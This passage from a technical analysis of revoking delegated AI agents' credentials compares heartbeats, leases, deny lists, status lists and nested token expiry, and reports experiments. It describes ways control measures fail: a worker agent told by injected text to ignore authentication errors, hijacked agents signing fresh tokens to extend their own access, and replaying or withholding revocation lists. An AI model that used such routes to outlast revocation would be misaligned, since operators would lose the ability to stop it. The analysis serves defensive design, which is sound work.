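If A is a whole number of intervals, this is the same as v < nh + A + h. The last heartbeat's interval began at nh, which is no later than r, so the verifier must refuse by the time its clock shows r + A + h. If that clock runs slow by ε, the refusal comes ε later in real time. With a maximum age A of 30 seconds, an interval h of 10 seconds and clocks within ε = 1 second of each other, the verifier refuses at most 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds after r.

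The extra interval comes from the rounding. If the orchestrating agent stops at 09:10:00, just after signing a heartbeat for the interval that begins then, the host accepts that heartbeat until its clock shows 09:10:40, 40 seconds later. If the orchestrating agent stops at 09:10:09 instead, the host accepts the same heartbeat for only 31 more seconds. An agent that holds the latest heartbeat therefore keeps its access for between 30 and 40 seconds after the orchestrating agent stops, plus or minus any clock skew.

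The countdown starts when the parent stops signing, so the total delay also includes the time the operator takes to notice the problem and shut the parent down.

### What the experiments measured

Deochake ran the benchmarks on one Apple M2 workstation. With ten-second heartbeats, the longest measured window was 39.2 seconds against a bound of 40, excluding clock skew. With two-second heartbeats, it was 7.8 seconds against a bound of 8. In a separate test, a child received one heartbeat and then lost contact with its parent. The verifier accepted the heartbeat when it was zero to three intervals old and refused it at four. These results confirm that the software counts intervals correctly. They are weaker evidence about a real deployment, where the parent and verifier would run on separate machines with separate clocks.

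In another experiment, five worker agents, each driven by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model, were making tool calls continuously when Deochake killed their orchestrating agent. With one-hour OAuth tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds before observation ended. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then stopped, within the 20-second bound for the settings used. The workers made about four calls a second in both runs, so the difference in totals came entirely from how long they kept making calls. Longer observation would have raised the OAuth total, since a full hour at the same rate would allow about 14,000 calls. A five-minute token would allow about 1,200.

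Deochake also gave a worker a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep going. When the only protection was a guardrail, software that filters what a model reads and writes, the worker made 20 calls after revocation. With heartbeats, all ten of its attempts failed. Obeying the instruction made no difference because the check took place outside the model. This is an advantage over guardrails, but a service that rejects expired tokens has it too.

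Lost heartbeats can also stop agents that nobody has revoked. Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 intervals, with heartbeats lost at random. The verifier wrongly refused 0.15% of requests when 10% of heartbeats were lost, and 1.24% when 30% were lost. An agent that has been running for a while has to miss four heartbeats in a row before the verifier refuses it. If each heartbeat is lost with probability p, the chance of this is p⁴, or only 0.01% at 10% loss.

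The start of the run probably accounts for most of the difference, because a child that misses its very first heartbeat has nothing to present. Over 100 intervals, the expected share of wrong refusals is

(p + p² + p³ + 97p⁴) / 100,

which gives 0.12% at 10% loss and 1.20% at 30%, close to the simulated figures. Agents that already hold a heartbeat would therefore do better at 10% loss than the published figure suggests.

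Real networks rarely lose messages independently, though. If a link goes down for 40 seconds, every agent behind it stops, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work. Agents can also miss heartbeats when they rely on each other to pass them on. When 100 simulated agents each forwarded heartbeats to three others, about 11% of the agents could not be reached, and the verifier refused 10.8% of requests however reliable the links were. Forwarding to five others removed the problem in the simulation.

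### Heartbeats compared with short-lived tokens

Deochake claims a 90-fold reduction in exposure, calculated by dividing the 3,600 seconds of a one-hour token by 40 seconds. An hour is a generous baseline for an agent that does narrow delegated work. With a five-minute baseline, which Subramanian and Sengupta list as an option and which also appears in Deochake's results, the reduction is 300/40, or 7.5-fold.

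Even that gain depends on the choice of lifetime. An agent that renews a 40-second token every ten seconds has the same 40-second window and can tolerate the same 30-second interruption. Heartbeats reduce the work needed for such a short window. A thousand agents on 40-second tokens would make 100 renewal requests a second. With heartbeats, the parent signs once every ten seconds and sends out about 17 kilobytes a second in total. Nobody can forge a heartbeat and its contents aren't secret, so even a relay that the operator doesn't trust can carry it.

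The preprint's comparison table classifies heartbeats as an offline method but excludes short-lived certificates because an authority must renew them. This treats the two unequally, since both methods shift the need for connectivity to the holder. Heartbeats also require the holder to have a delivery channel that works every few seconds.

The parent's location also matters. On the ship whose satellite link can fail for 12 hours, the agents stop working 30 to 40 seconds after the link fails if the orchestrating agent is on shore. If the orchestrating agent is on board, the heartbeats keep arriving, but an operator on shore can't reach it to stop them until the link is restored.

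A heartbeat also limits only the requests that a verifier checks against it. If the coding agent has already used its credential to obtain an ordinary access token from a cloud provider, that token keeps working after the heartbeats stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* therefore considers heartbeats effective only if they also cover derived credentials and operations that a service has already accepted.

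### Cutting off one child

In the opening example, the operator wants to stop the coding agent but let the orchestrating agent's other helpers continue. Deochake proposes that the parent stop sending heartbeats to the unwanted child. The child's last heartbeat then gets too old, while its siblings keep working.

A heartbeat doesn't name a child, so this works only if the child doesn't get heartbeats from another source. The coding agent could take one from a sibling, a relay or network traffic, and that heartbeat would pass all four checks. The attacker in Deochake's threat model can intercept any message on the network, and so could defeat this form of revocation.

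A stolen child key causes the same problem. In one experiment, a thief with a copy of a child's key worked alongside the real agent for as long as the parent ran. Both lost access 13.2 seconds after Deochake revoked the parent. The operator can therefore remove the thief within the bound, but only by also stopping the real agent and all its siblings.

The parent could instead sign a separate heartbeat for each child and include the child's identifier in the signed text. Deochake measured 0.052 milliseconds to generate a heartbeat, so a thousand would take only about 52 milliseconds of computing every ten seconds. The parent could no longer send a single broadcast to all its children, but Micali's scheme already worked this way, with a separate chain for each certificate.

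### Whether the bound holds for grandchildren

According to the preprint's abstract, all descendants lose access within the bound when heartbeats stop. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) accepts this claim and credits the scheme with cascading revocation, subject to its assumptions about timing and keys. The preprint's procedure, as printed, supports a narrower claim because it checks the heartbeat of only one parent.

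If the operator shuts down the orchestrating agent while the coding agent and the changelog agent keep running, the coding agent's requests fail within 41 seconds. But the changelog agent presents heartbeats from the coding agent, which still has its heartbeat key. The published procedure doesn't make the coding agent stop signing when its parent is shut down. The host therefore keeps accepting the changelog agent until its token expires, and Deochake suggests token lifetimes such as 24 hours.

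One fix is for the verifier to require a fresh heartbeat from every ancestor. A stopped ancestor's heartbeats all go stale at the same time, so the bound stays at 41 seconds at any depth. Each extra level adds one signature check, which took 0.079 milliseconds in Deochake's measurements. The host also needs a trustworthy copy of every ancestor's public heartbeat key, which it could take from the signed tokens in the delegation chain.

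Alternatively, every parent could stop signing when its own parent's heartbeat lapses. The delays then add up, to as much as 82 seconds for a grandchild and 123 seconds one level further down, and a hijacked parent would keep signing anyway.

Deochake tested a tree of 49 agents on four levels: one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After the root was shut down, the verifier refused all 48 other agents within the 20-second bound. The slowest agents on the three lower levels lost access after 16.0, 16.0 and 15.4 seconds. These times don't grow with depth, which suggests that the tested software checked every ancestor. That fits Deochake's statement that the number of signature checks grows with depth. But the times would be the same if the test had stopped every parent's heartbeats at once. Either way, someone who implements only the procedure printed in the paper will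 not get this result.

In a smaller test with three levels, the verifier refused the grandchild after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second bound. Deochake counts this as a pass. The excess may come from how often the test sent requests, but the preprint describes the bound as deterministic.

### Heartbeats signed in advance and stolen parent keys

A parent that expects to lose contact can sign heartbeats for future intervals and hand them out early. In Deochake's simulation, a buffer of three intervals cut wrong refusals at 10% loss from 0.15% to 0.01%. Heartbeats already handed out remain valid after the parent decides to stop, though the preprint describes the buffer as an improvement that doesn't weaken safety. If the children already hold the next three when the parent shuts down, the bound rises from 41 seconds to 71. Enough heartbeats to carry the ship through a 12-hour outage would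 give a revoked agent 12 more hours. Deochake advises limiting the buffer to a small multiple of the maximum heartbeat age. The preprint's other remedy is to replace the parent's heartbeat key, which requires contacting the verifiers.

Someone who steals a parent's heartbeat key can defeat the scheme by signing heartbeats after the operator has stopped the parent. Deochake accepts this in the preprint and falls back on removing the key from every verifier over the network. To make theft less likely, Deochake keeps heartbeat keys in a secure enclave (protected hardware that can use a key without revealing it) and argues that misusing a key would then require attacking the hardware itself.

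That argument fails if an attacker controls the parent's program, because the program must be able to request a heartbeat from the enclave every ten seconds. A full day of heartbeats is 8,640 signatures. At the speed Deochake measured on the workstation, the attacker could collect them in under half a second and pass them to the children before the operator reacts. To prevent this, the enclave needs its own trustworthy clock and must refuse to sign heartbeats for future intervals, which also rules out the buffer.

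Protecting only the heartbeat key isn't enough either, because an agent derives it from its identity key. A thief with the identity key can calculate the heartbeat key and the private keys of every descendant. Deochake lists a stolen child key among the threats that heartbeats limit, which holds if the child has no children of its own. But a thief with a coordinator's identity key can sign heartbeats for every agent below it, and a verifier that checks only one parent will keep accepting them after the root has stopped signing its own.

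### Lease-CAP

In Lease-CAP, a specification by Sirraya Labs, the issuer supplies the proofs of freshness. The specification is an Editor's Draft intended for a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) community group, and is neither a W3C standard nor on track to become one. The holder contacts the issuer at intervals and receives a signed response with the time of the contact. The capability is active for a set period after that time. It then becomes stale, and the verifier refuses requests until the holder contacts the issuer again. If the holder doesn't do so within a further grace period, the capability expires and the issuer has to create a new one. The issuer refuses to renew a capability it has revoked.

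| Design | What the agent must keep receiving | What one proof covers | Longest exposure at suggested settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanian and Sengupta | A new token | One token | About 5 minutes |
| Micali | A 20-byte hash value | One certificate | One period, a day in the main example |
| Deochake | A signed heartbeat | All children of one parent | 41 seconds |
| Sirraya Labs | A signed response from the issuer | One capability | 1 hour to 7 days |

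Lease-CAP avoids two of the weaknesses in Deochake's published design. Each response contains a hash of the capability it renews, so an agent can't use a sibling's response. Verification also requires every capability in a delegation chain to be active at the same moment, so a grandchild loses access when any ancestor's lease expires. But Lease-CAP requires every holder to be able to reach the issuer.

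The suggested periods are far longer than Deochake's. The shortest is one hour, for busy APIs, which equals the lifetime of the OAuth token that Deochake used as a baseline. Financial transactions get two hours, and small connected devices get seven days. An optional offline mode lets verifiers accept a stale capability for longer when they can't reach the issuer. The mechanism allows shorter periods, but they would bring back the renewal load of short-lived tokens.

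Sirraya Labs notes that a verifier that doesn't support leases can ignore them and treat the capability as an ordinary one, but advises against this in production. Heartbeats carry a similar risk, because a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry date can accept a 24-hour token for 24 hours after the heartbeats stop. An operator therefore has to upgrade every service that accepts the tokens to check heartbeats before relying on them to allow longer token lifetimes.

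## Deny lists and how they reach an offline verifier

With a deny list, the issuer tells verifiers which unexpired tokens to refuse, whereas expiry and heartbeats end an agent's authority by withholding something it needs. The issuer can use the list to stop the coding agent within seconds without stopping its siblings, which Deochake's shared heartbeats can't do reliably. But any verifier that hasn't received the list will accept the agent's token until it expires.

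Revocation doesn't change the token, so an offline verifier can reject a revoked token only if it has received the deny list entry. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article from the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, makes a similar point about web certificates. The entry on the list is the only record that a certificate must not be used, so deleting the entry would restore the certificate. An attacker can likewise restore a revoked agent's access by removing its entry, substituting an older list or blocking delivery.

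### One cycle from revocation to refusal

Legant, a service that issues delegation tokens to AI agents, publishes its deny list as a signed snapshot. Suppose the company in the running example uses the settings in Legant's documentation. At 09:10:00 the operator marks the coding agent's token as revoked. Legant's issuer creates every delegation token itself, so it already has the token's identifier. In the running example, however, the orchestrating agent signed the token offline, so it would first have to report the identifier to the issuer.

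The issuer collects the identifiers of all revoked, unexpired tokens into a snapshot. It adds a version number, the time of issue and an expiry time one minute later, then signs the snapshot with the same key it uses for tokens. The repository host polls for a new snapshot every ten seconds, and a cache on the server can delay a new one by up to five more seconds. If the issuer publishes version 42 at 09:10:00, the host should have it by about 09:10:15.

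The host checks the snapshot's signature, issuer and expiry time, and compares its version number with the current snapshot's. If the new number is lower, the host keeps its current snapshot. Otherwise it loads the new identifiers into memory. When the coding agent asks to write a file at 09:10:20, the token passes the ordinary checks, but the host finds the token's identifier in memory and refuses the request. The lookup needs no network call, and the exposure window is about 15 seconds instead of 22 minutes.

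The host must look up every token in the delegation chain, because a hijacked agent can sign new tokens whose identifiers nobody has listed.

### Why short lifetimes keep the list small

Verifiers refuse expired tokens, so the issuer can drop an entry from the deny list once its token has expired. The number of entries is therefore at most the revocation rate multiplied by the longest token lifetime. If a large platform revokes one token a second and its tokens last 24 hours, the list can reach 86,400 identifiers, or about 1.4 megabytes at 16 bytes each. With five-minute tokens, the list never exceeds 300 identifiers, or 4.8 kilobytes, and the host can easily download all of it every few seconds.

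However, removing an entry at the exact moment the token expires is slightly too early. Suppose the host's clock runs 20 seconds slow. The issuer removes the coding agent's entry at 09:32:00, and the host fetches the new snapshot five seconds later, when its own clock shows 09:31:45. By that clock the token has not expired, and it is no longer on the list, so the host accepts the revoked agent again for 15 seconds. Legant's issuer has this gap because it selects only unexpired tokens for the list. An issuer can close the gap by keeping each entry slightly longer than the largest clock skew it expects, plus any grace period that verifiers allow.

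### Listing identifiers or storing one bit per token

The issuer can publish a list of the tokens it has revoked or the status of every token it has issued. Suppose one million tokens are live and the issuer has revoked 0.1% of them. With 128-bit identifiers, a list of the 1,000 revoked tokens takes 16 kilobytes. An array with one bit per token, set to 1 if the token is revoked, takes 125 kilobytes however many are revoked. The uncompressed array is smaller than the list when more than one token in 128, or about 0.8%, is revoked.

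Compression changes the comparison, because an array that is almost all zeros shrinks well and random identifiers hardly shrink at all. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) gives compressed sizes for this case of 2.2 kilobytes for the array and 16.4 kilobytes for the identifiers. If the operator has revoked 1% of the tokens, the sizes are 13.7 and 157.7 kilobytes. These sizes exclude signatures and other metadata.

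The theoretical minimum is not much lower. If revocations fall at random on a fraction p of n tokens, recording which tokens they are takes about n × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For a million tokens and p = 0.001, this comes to about 11,400 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes.

### The OAuth Token Status List

Looker and colleagues' specification defines a format for the bit array that different vendors can share. The issuer assigns each new token a position in the array and writes that position and the list's address into the token. To check the token, the host finds the stored list for that address and reads the bit at that position. The issuer can use two bits per token to add a "suspended" status, which an operator could use to stop an agent during an investigation and let it continue afterwards.

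Few designs for agents in this field can refer to anything as settled as the IETF's *Token Status List (TSL)* (2026), which Coetzee's and Ardur's designs both build on. The IETF's OAuth working group, rather than one individual, produced the specification. According to its document history, the IETF's steering group approved it on 4 June 2026, and in November the IETF's editors were still preparing it for publication as a proposed standard.

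Two optional but recommended fields control how long a verifier keeps a list. The "ttl" field (time to live) gives the number of seconds after which the verifier should look for a newer copy. The "exp" field gives the time after which it must not rely on the list. Suppose the issuer signs a list at 09:00 with a "ttl" of ten minutes and an "exp" of 09:30, and the host downloads it at 09:09. To spread the load, Looker and colleagues recommend counting the ten minutes from the download, so the host looks again at 09:19. If the operator revokes the coding agent at 09:10, the agent keeps its access for another nine minutes. For critical uses, they describe a stricter method that counts from signing, so the host would look again at 09:10. If the next download fails, the host may keep using the old list until 09:30.

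A host that has never seen a token from an issuer may not have stored the relevant list, and Coetzee's draft forbids it to fetch one during the authorization decision. Looker and colleagues provide an optional index of all the lists an issuer publishes, so verifiers can download them in advance. Downloading whole lists also avoids the privacy problem that helped end online certificate checking, because the issuer can see that the host fetched a list covering many thousands of tokens, but not which token the host wanted to check.

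Bit arrays fit short-lived agent tokens less well than the size figures suggest. A thousand agents that replace their 300-second tokens every 200 seconds use up 432,000 positions a day, though at most about 1,500 tokens are live at once. The issuer can group tokens into lists by expiry time and retire each list when its last token expires. Ardur avoids the problem by giving list positions only to missions, not to the shorter grants made under them.

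An agent that delegates offline signs a token without contacting the issuer, so it cannot get a fresh position on the list for that token. The issuer could hand out blocks of positions in advance, but a hijacked agent could then pick an unused one each time it signed a new token. In Coetzee's draft, the status field is optional and the verifier checks only the tokens that have one, so a hijacked agent could also leave it out. The list is therefore reliable only for tokens whose positions the issuer itself assigned.

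### Compressed sets

Browsers need revocation lists for far more certificates than any agent platform has tokens. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, counts about three thousand such lists totaling 300 megabytes, too much for users to download every day. *CRLite* (Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, 2017) proposed combining all of them into one compact file for browsers.

*Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) describes the version that Mozilla now uses. A clubcard has two stages. The first is a filter that flags every revoked certificate and, by mistake, a few good ones. The second stores one bit for each flagged certificate, which separates the revoked ones from the good ones.

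For the million tokens in the example, the first stage would use nine bits per revoked token, or 9,000 bits. It would wrongly flag one in 512 good tokens, or about 1,950. The second stage needs one bit for each of the 2,950 flagged tokens, which include the 1,000 revoked ones. With 2% overhead, the total is about 12,200 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes. This is close to the theoretical minimum, but it is only about 700 bytes smaller than the ordinary compressed array, so an agent platform with a million tokens has little reason to adopt the more complicated method.

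On 31 October 2024, Mozilla's servers encoded the status of 903 million live certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones in 7.0 megabytes. If revocations were random, the minimum would be 8.8 megabytes. Clubcards can be smaller because some issuers revoke certificates far more often than others, and clubcards handle each issuer separately. Mozilla's *CRLite*, which announces the system's release to all desktop Firefox users, reports an average download of 300 kilobytes a day, with updates every 12 hours. Chrome's hand-picked lists use about 600 kilobytes and cover only 1% of revocations.

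The builder of a Clubcard must know every valid certificate. Otherwise, the builder can't identify the valid ones that the first stage flags by mistake, and a browser might treat an unknown certificate as revoked. Mozilla finds them in public logs where authorities record the certificates they issue. In tests with Firefox's preview version, about 5% of revocation checks involved certificates that the downloaded files did not cover, probably new ones and those from private issuers. Log operators typically have 24 hours to make a new certificate visible. A five-minute agent token would expire long before that, and no log exists for tokens that agents sign offline.

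### Accumulators

A cryptographic accumulator reduces the list to a single number. In one well-known construction, the issuer assigns each valid token a prime number and calculates

A = g^(x₁ × x₂ × x₃) mod N

for three tokens with the primes x₁, x₂ and x₃, where g and N are public values. Each holder gets a witness, which is the same calculation without the holder's own prime. The coding agent, with x₂, has the witness w = g^(x₁ × x₃) mod N. The host raises w to the power x₂ and accepts the token if the result is A. It stores only the current A, which takes a few hundred bytes whether there are three tokens or a million.

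To revoke the third token, the issuer publishes a new value of A without x₃. The revoked agent can't calculate a witness that matches it. The coding agent's token wasn't revoked, but its witness still includes x₃, so the witness no longer matches and has to be updated. In this construction, issuing a token also changes A, so a system that creates five tokens a second would have to update every holder's witness continually or batch the changes, which delays revocation.

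Subramanian and Sengupta list an accumulator as one option for agents. Each token carries its witness and the number of the period it belongs to. They call this option "complex cryptography to manage". Looker and colleagues decided against accumulators because, as of 2026, accumulators still have scaling problems and no standard. Accumulators also don't remove the delivery problem, because a host that hasn't received the new value of A still accepts the revoked agent's old witness.

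### Portable revocation statements

All these forms describe many tokens at once. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from July, instead proposes a separate signed statement for each revocation.

A revocation statement identifies the authorisation it revokes, who revoked it and when. The verifier accepts the statement only if the signature matches a key it has already linked to that revoker. It also checks the authorisation's identifier and a hash of the action it authorises. The hash stops someone from applying a genuine revocation of one authorisation to another that reuses the same identifier.

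A verifier can check a statement without trusting whoever delivers it, so the statement can travel by any route. A technician could bring one to the air-gapped plant on a memory stick, and the controller could check it with its stored key. Another agent or an untrusted relay could also deliver it. A statement that somebody permanently revoked a token remains true however old it is, whereas yesterday's list can't show that a token is still valid today.

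A verifier can't tell whether it has received every revocation statement. If it has none for the coding agent's token, either nobody revoked the token or the statement got lost. Schrock therefore forbids treating the absence of a statement as proof that a token is still valid, and requires separate, recent evidence of its status. Statements can supplement a list at sites that are hard to reach but can't replace it.

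Revocation also depends on the verifier's clock, because Schrock requires verifiers to refuse a statement whose revocation time is still in the future. An attacker who sets the plant controller's clock back a day would make the controller ignore today's revocations until the clock catches up.

| Form | What the verifier stores | Size with 1,000 of 1,000,000 tokens revoked | Main difficulty for agents |
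|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier feed (Legant) | Revoked identifiers | 16 kB | Grows with every revocation |
| Token Status List (Looker and colleagues) | One bit per token | 125 kB, or 2.2 kB compressed | The issuer must assign each token a position |
| Clubcard (Schanck) | Two compact filters | About 1.5 kB | The builder must know every valid token |
| Accumulator (Subramanian and Sengupta) | One number | A few hundred bytes | Holders need new witnesses after every change |
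| Portable statements (Schrock) | One statement per revocation | About 600 kB | The verifier can't tell whether one is missing |

The identifier feed is the simplest choice when verifiers are online between requests, tokens are short-lived and revocations are rare. The Token Status List has a common format, so it suits longer-lived grants that several organisations must check.

### Push signals as prompts to refresh

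If a revocation happens just after a host polls for updates, the host does not learn of it until the next poll. The issuer can shorten the wait by notifying the host. The OpenID Foundation published two specifications for such notifications in August 2025. The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) defines how one system sends signed security events to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the types of event. One type, "credential-change", reports that someone has created, revoked, updated or deleted a credential.

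Ardur treats these events as statements of fact rather than commands, so a host that receives one fetches the latest Token Status List and uses that to decide whether the token is revoked. In the meantime, it can set aside the affected missions and refuse requests under them. If the host polls every minute and last did so at 09:09:55, an event at 09:10:02 lets it refuse the coding agent almost immediately instead of at 09:10:55.

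This arrangement tolerates errors in the notifications. If the network loses an event, the host learns of the revocation at its next poll. If events arrive twice or in the wrong order, the host downloads a list it didn't need. However, if an event arrives before the new list is available, the host downloads the old list, which doesn't show the revocation. The issuer should therefore publish the list before sending the event.

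An operator can't count on the shorter delay, because an attacker who can block the list can probably block the event too, so the guaranteed delay is still the polling delay. Two details can also cancel the benefit. SSF uses polling unless the receiver asks for push delivery, so an operator who keeps the default only gains a second thing to poll. CAEP events identify a subject, such as a user or an account, and not a delegation, so each Ardur deployment has to work out for itself which missions an event refers to.

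### Replaying, withholding and forging lists

An attacker who controls the host's network connection, or a server that stores copies of the list, can't alter a signed list but can replay an old one. Every list the issuer signed before 09:10 is genuine but doesn't include the coding agent. Legant numbers its lists, so a host that has already received number 42 rejects number 41. A host that has just restarted and lost the last version number can't make this check. It then depends on the list's expiry time, which limits the replay to one minute in Legant.

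The Token Status List has no version number, so a host has to compare signing times to tell which list is newer. Looker and colleagues recommend checking these times only where the verifier has its own rules on freshness. This makes the expiry time more important, but it is optional. In the specification's sample list, "ttl" is 12 hours but "exp" is 7,000 days after signing, or about 19 years. The sample only illustrates the format, but a developer who copied its values would let an attacker replay an old list for as long as any token lasts.

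A less obvious mistake is to measure a list's age from the time of download. According to Ratify's *Revocation*, the documentation of a commercial delegation system for agents, API gateways refresh their lists every 60 seconds and refuse requests after 300 seconds without a usable one. Each list is valid for one hour. The gateways measure the refresh interval from the last fetch, and the documentation describes no check that a new list is more recent than the old one. Under those rules, if an attacker supplied the same old list every minute, each fetch would look successful and the gateway would accept a revoked agent for up to an hour instead of five minutes. A verifier can prevent this by calculating the list's age from its signed time of issue.

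Withholding is simpler than replay because the attacker only has to drop the new list. Signatures don't help, since the host receives nothing to check. The host can see only that its stored list is getting older, which also happens during an ordinary outage.

Looker and colleagues allow a token's holder to fetch the deny list, so a maintenance agent could bring a recent copy to the isolated plant controller along with its token. A hijacked agent would bring the last list signed before the agent was revoked, and the controller would accept that list until it expired. A short-lived list delivered by the agent therefore works much like a heartbeat and also requires the agent to stay connected.

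A deny list can only take permission away, so someone who added false entries could stop legitimate agents but couldn't gain access. Checking the list's signature against a stored key prevents this as long as the key stays secret. A thief who obtains the key can do more damage by signing an empty list, which restores every revoked token. Under Legant's rule, the thief could also give that list the highest possible version number, and hosts would then reject every genuine list that followed. Legant signs lists and tokens with the same key, so one theft compromises both. The Token Status List allows a separate organisation to sign the lists with its own key, so someone who steals the token key can't also erase revocations. Recovering from the theft of either key requires replacing it at every verifier.

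Someone with permission to revoke tokens can also flood the list. A hijacked orchestrating agent that is allowed to revoke the tokens it signs could sign a million tokens and revoke them all. In an identifier feed, those entries would take 16 megabytes, and hosts might fail to download them before the next poll. A status list is harder to inflate, because a one-bit array for a million tokens takes at most 125 kilobytes and the issuer decides who gets a position. An issuer can protect an identifier feed by limiting how many entries each agent may add.

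A genuine emergency can have the same effect. Schanck calculates that if an authority with 180 million certificates had to revoke half of them at once, its share of the file would grow from 0.29 to 25.4 megabytes. If it revoked all 14 million certificates from one bad week, its share would be 10.6 megabytes. Grouping certificates by expiry time as well would reduce that to 0.27 megabytes, because a group in which every certificate is revoked takes almost no space. Agent platforms can use the same grouping, but when an operator has to cancel everything one agent has signed, it is usually quicker to refuse that agent's key.

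### Failing open or closed at a single lookup

A lookup can end in three ways. If the token is on the list, the host refuses it. If the token isn't on the list and the list is recent, the host accepts it. If the list is missing, or is too old and doesn't include the token, the host can't determine whether the token has been revoked and needs a rule for that case. A host that fails open accepts the token, and a host that fails closed refuses it.

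Suppose the host loses its connection to the issuer just after downloading a snapshot that the issuer signed at 09:09:50. The operator revokes the coding agent at 09:10:00, and at 09:15 the agent asks to write a file. The host's snapshot doesn't list the agent, and Legant fails open by default when a snapshot is stale, so the host accepts this write and every later one until the token expires at 09:32. Legant also lets the host fail closed once the snapshot is more than 30 seconds old. The host would then refuse the coding agent from 09:10:20, but it would also refuse every other agent with a token from that issuer until the connection returned.

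The specifications differ on which rule to use. Coetzee requires verifiers to fail closed in every such case. Ratify lets a verifier keep using its stored list after a failed refresh until the list reaches its maximum age. Its suggested maximum for machines that work offline is one hour, which would stop the agents on the ship one hour into a 12-hour outage. Looker and colleagues say that a verifier "should" reject a token when a status check fails, and in IETF documents "should" permits exceptions for good reason. In January 2026, Orie Steele, an IETF reviewer, objected to this wording for tokens whose position lies outside the list, and asked what it would mean to accept a token whose status nobody could state. The specification now uses "must" for that case but still "should" for the others.

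If a host fails closed, an attacker can stop legitimate work by blocking the list for a few minutes, because the host then refuses everyone. Operators need to know quickly whether they face an attack on their tokens or a lost connection. Coetzee requires each decision record to distinguish a violation from an unavailable dependency, so a sudden run of refusals for missing lists would suggest a problem with the network rather than with the agents.

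Failing open, on the other hand, provides no guarantee beyond the token's expiry. If an attacker blocks every list after 09:10, the host decides as if nobody had revoked anything. The list still helps when nobody interferes with delivery, but the person most likely to block it is the one whose access the operator is revoking. If an operator extends token lifetimes from five minutes to 24 hours because the verifiers now check a list that fails open, the worst-case exposure also rises to 24 hours.

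## Cascading invalidation through delegation chains

When the operator revokes the coding agent's token at 09:10, the changelog agent still has the token that the coding agent signed for it at 09:05. The issuer has never seen that token, so it can't put it on a deny list. Cascading invalidation is the rule that revoking one grant also invalidates the grants that depend on it. An offline verifier can apply the rule by looking up every ancestor of a token, by checking one root grant for the whole job, or by relying on expiry times that are never later for a child token than for its parent.

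### Looking up every ancestor

The changelog agent has to present its whole delegation chain with each call. The host finds the coding agent's token on its stored deny list and refuses the call, even though the changelog agent's own token isn't listed. A single entry cancels every token derived from the listed one, including any that the coding agent signs later. The companion specification that Niyikiza sketches would work this way, so the issuer wouldn't have to track derived tokens.

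The operator still needs to know one identifier. If the orchestrating agent never reported the identifier of the coding agent's token, the nearest token the operator can revoke is the orchestrating agent's own, which stops all its helpers. The operator can instead list the coding agent's public key as revoked, since that key appears in every chain that passes through that agent.

In an example from Subramanian and Sengupta, a user planning a holiday gives a coordinating agent, Atlas, a budget of $5,000, and Atlas lets a second agent, Skyway, reserve flights for up to $1,500. If the user revokes Atlas's token as an emergency stop, a booking service that follows Skyway's chain upwards finds the revoked grant and refuses the booking. Atlas also revokes tokens when nothing has gone wrong. Once the user approves the plan, Atlas cancels its helpers' tokens for holding seats and rooms and issues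 new ones for paying.

*Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) instead handles the cascade in the issuer's database. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft whose March 2026 version expired in September. The issuer signs every token, including delegated ones, and each token contains the identifiers of all its ancestors. To revoke a token, the issuer finds every token in its database that lists the revoked one as an ancestor and marks them all as revoked. The verifier then looks up only the last token's identifier.

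For an offline verifier, this design has two weaknesses. The deny list needs an entry for every descendant, so one revocation near the top of a large tree can add thousands. The search also finds only the tokens that exist when it runs. Yakung's checks for an ordinary delegation request cover the parent token's signature, expiry and algorithm, but not whether it has been revoked, which the draft checks only when a human approves the delegation. Read literally, these rules would let a hijacked agent request a new child token just after its own was revoked, and the child would pass. A verifier could avoid both problems by looking up every ancestor listed in the token on the deny list.

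### One root grant for the whole job

Ardur needs only one lookup, however long the delegation chain is. Every delegation grant names exactly one mission, which is the overall grant for the job. The verifier checks the status at that mission's position in the Token Status List. If the mission is revoked or suspended, the verifier must refuse every grant that names it, even if the grant hasn't expired or an agent signed it after the revocation. Nobody has to list or count these grants.

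This rule works only if the verifier also rejects any grant that names a different mission from its parent grant. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could sign a grant for its helper under a mission that is still running.

The rule is also coarse. If the website job is one mission, the operator can't use its status to stop only the coding agent, because Ardur makes separate statuses for individual grants optional and leaves them out of its base profile. The operator could instead have the orchestrating agent stop renewing the coding agent's grant, which would then expire within five minutes. If that is too slow, the operator could suspend the whole mission until the grant expires and then restore the mission, though this would briefly pause the other agents. Dividing the work into smaller missions gives finer control, but the issuer has to create more missions.

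### Nested expiry

Expiry can also cascade, but only if no child token can outlive its parent. Suppose there are four levels of agents with five-minute tokens. At 09:10 the issuer signs a token for the top agent that expires at 09:15, then immediately refuses any further renewals. If child tokens can outlive their parents, the top agent can sign a fresh five-minute token for the second agent just before 09:15. The second agent can do the same for the third just before 09:20, and the third for the fourth just before 09:25. The fourth agent's token then lasts until almost 09:30, about 20 minutes after the issuer's refusal.

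In general, let r be the time of the refusal, L the token lifetime and eₖ the expiry time of the token at level k. Without nesting,

e₁ ≤ r + L and eₖ ≤ eₖ₋₁ + L, so e₄ ≤ r + 4L.

If no child may outlive its parent, then

e₄ ≤ e₃ ≤ e₂ ≤ e₁ ≤ r + L.

Nesting token lifetimes cuts the longest exposure from 20 minutes to five, plus clock skew, regardless of the number of levels. This matters even more if an agent is hijacked, because it can create several keys and sign tokens to itself. Without nesting or a limit on depth, it could keep extending its access indefinitely.

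The delays add up only if the verifier ignores the expiry times of the earlier tokens. A verifier that requires every token in the chain to be current still gets the five-minute limit, because the whole chain fails when the top token expires. Niyikiza's draft requires both this check and nested expiry times. Nesting is essential when the verifier sees only the last token, because that token's expiry time then has to reflect those of all its ancestors.

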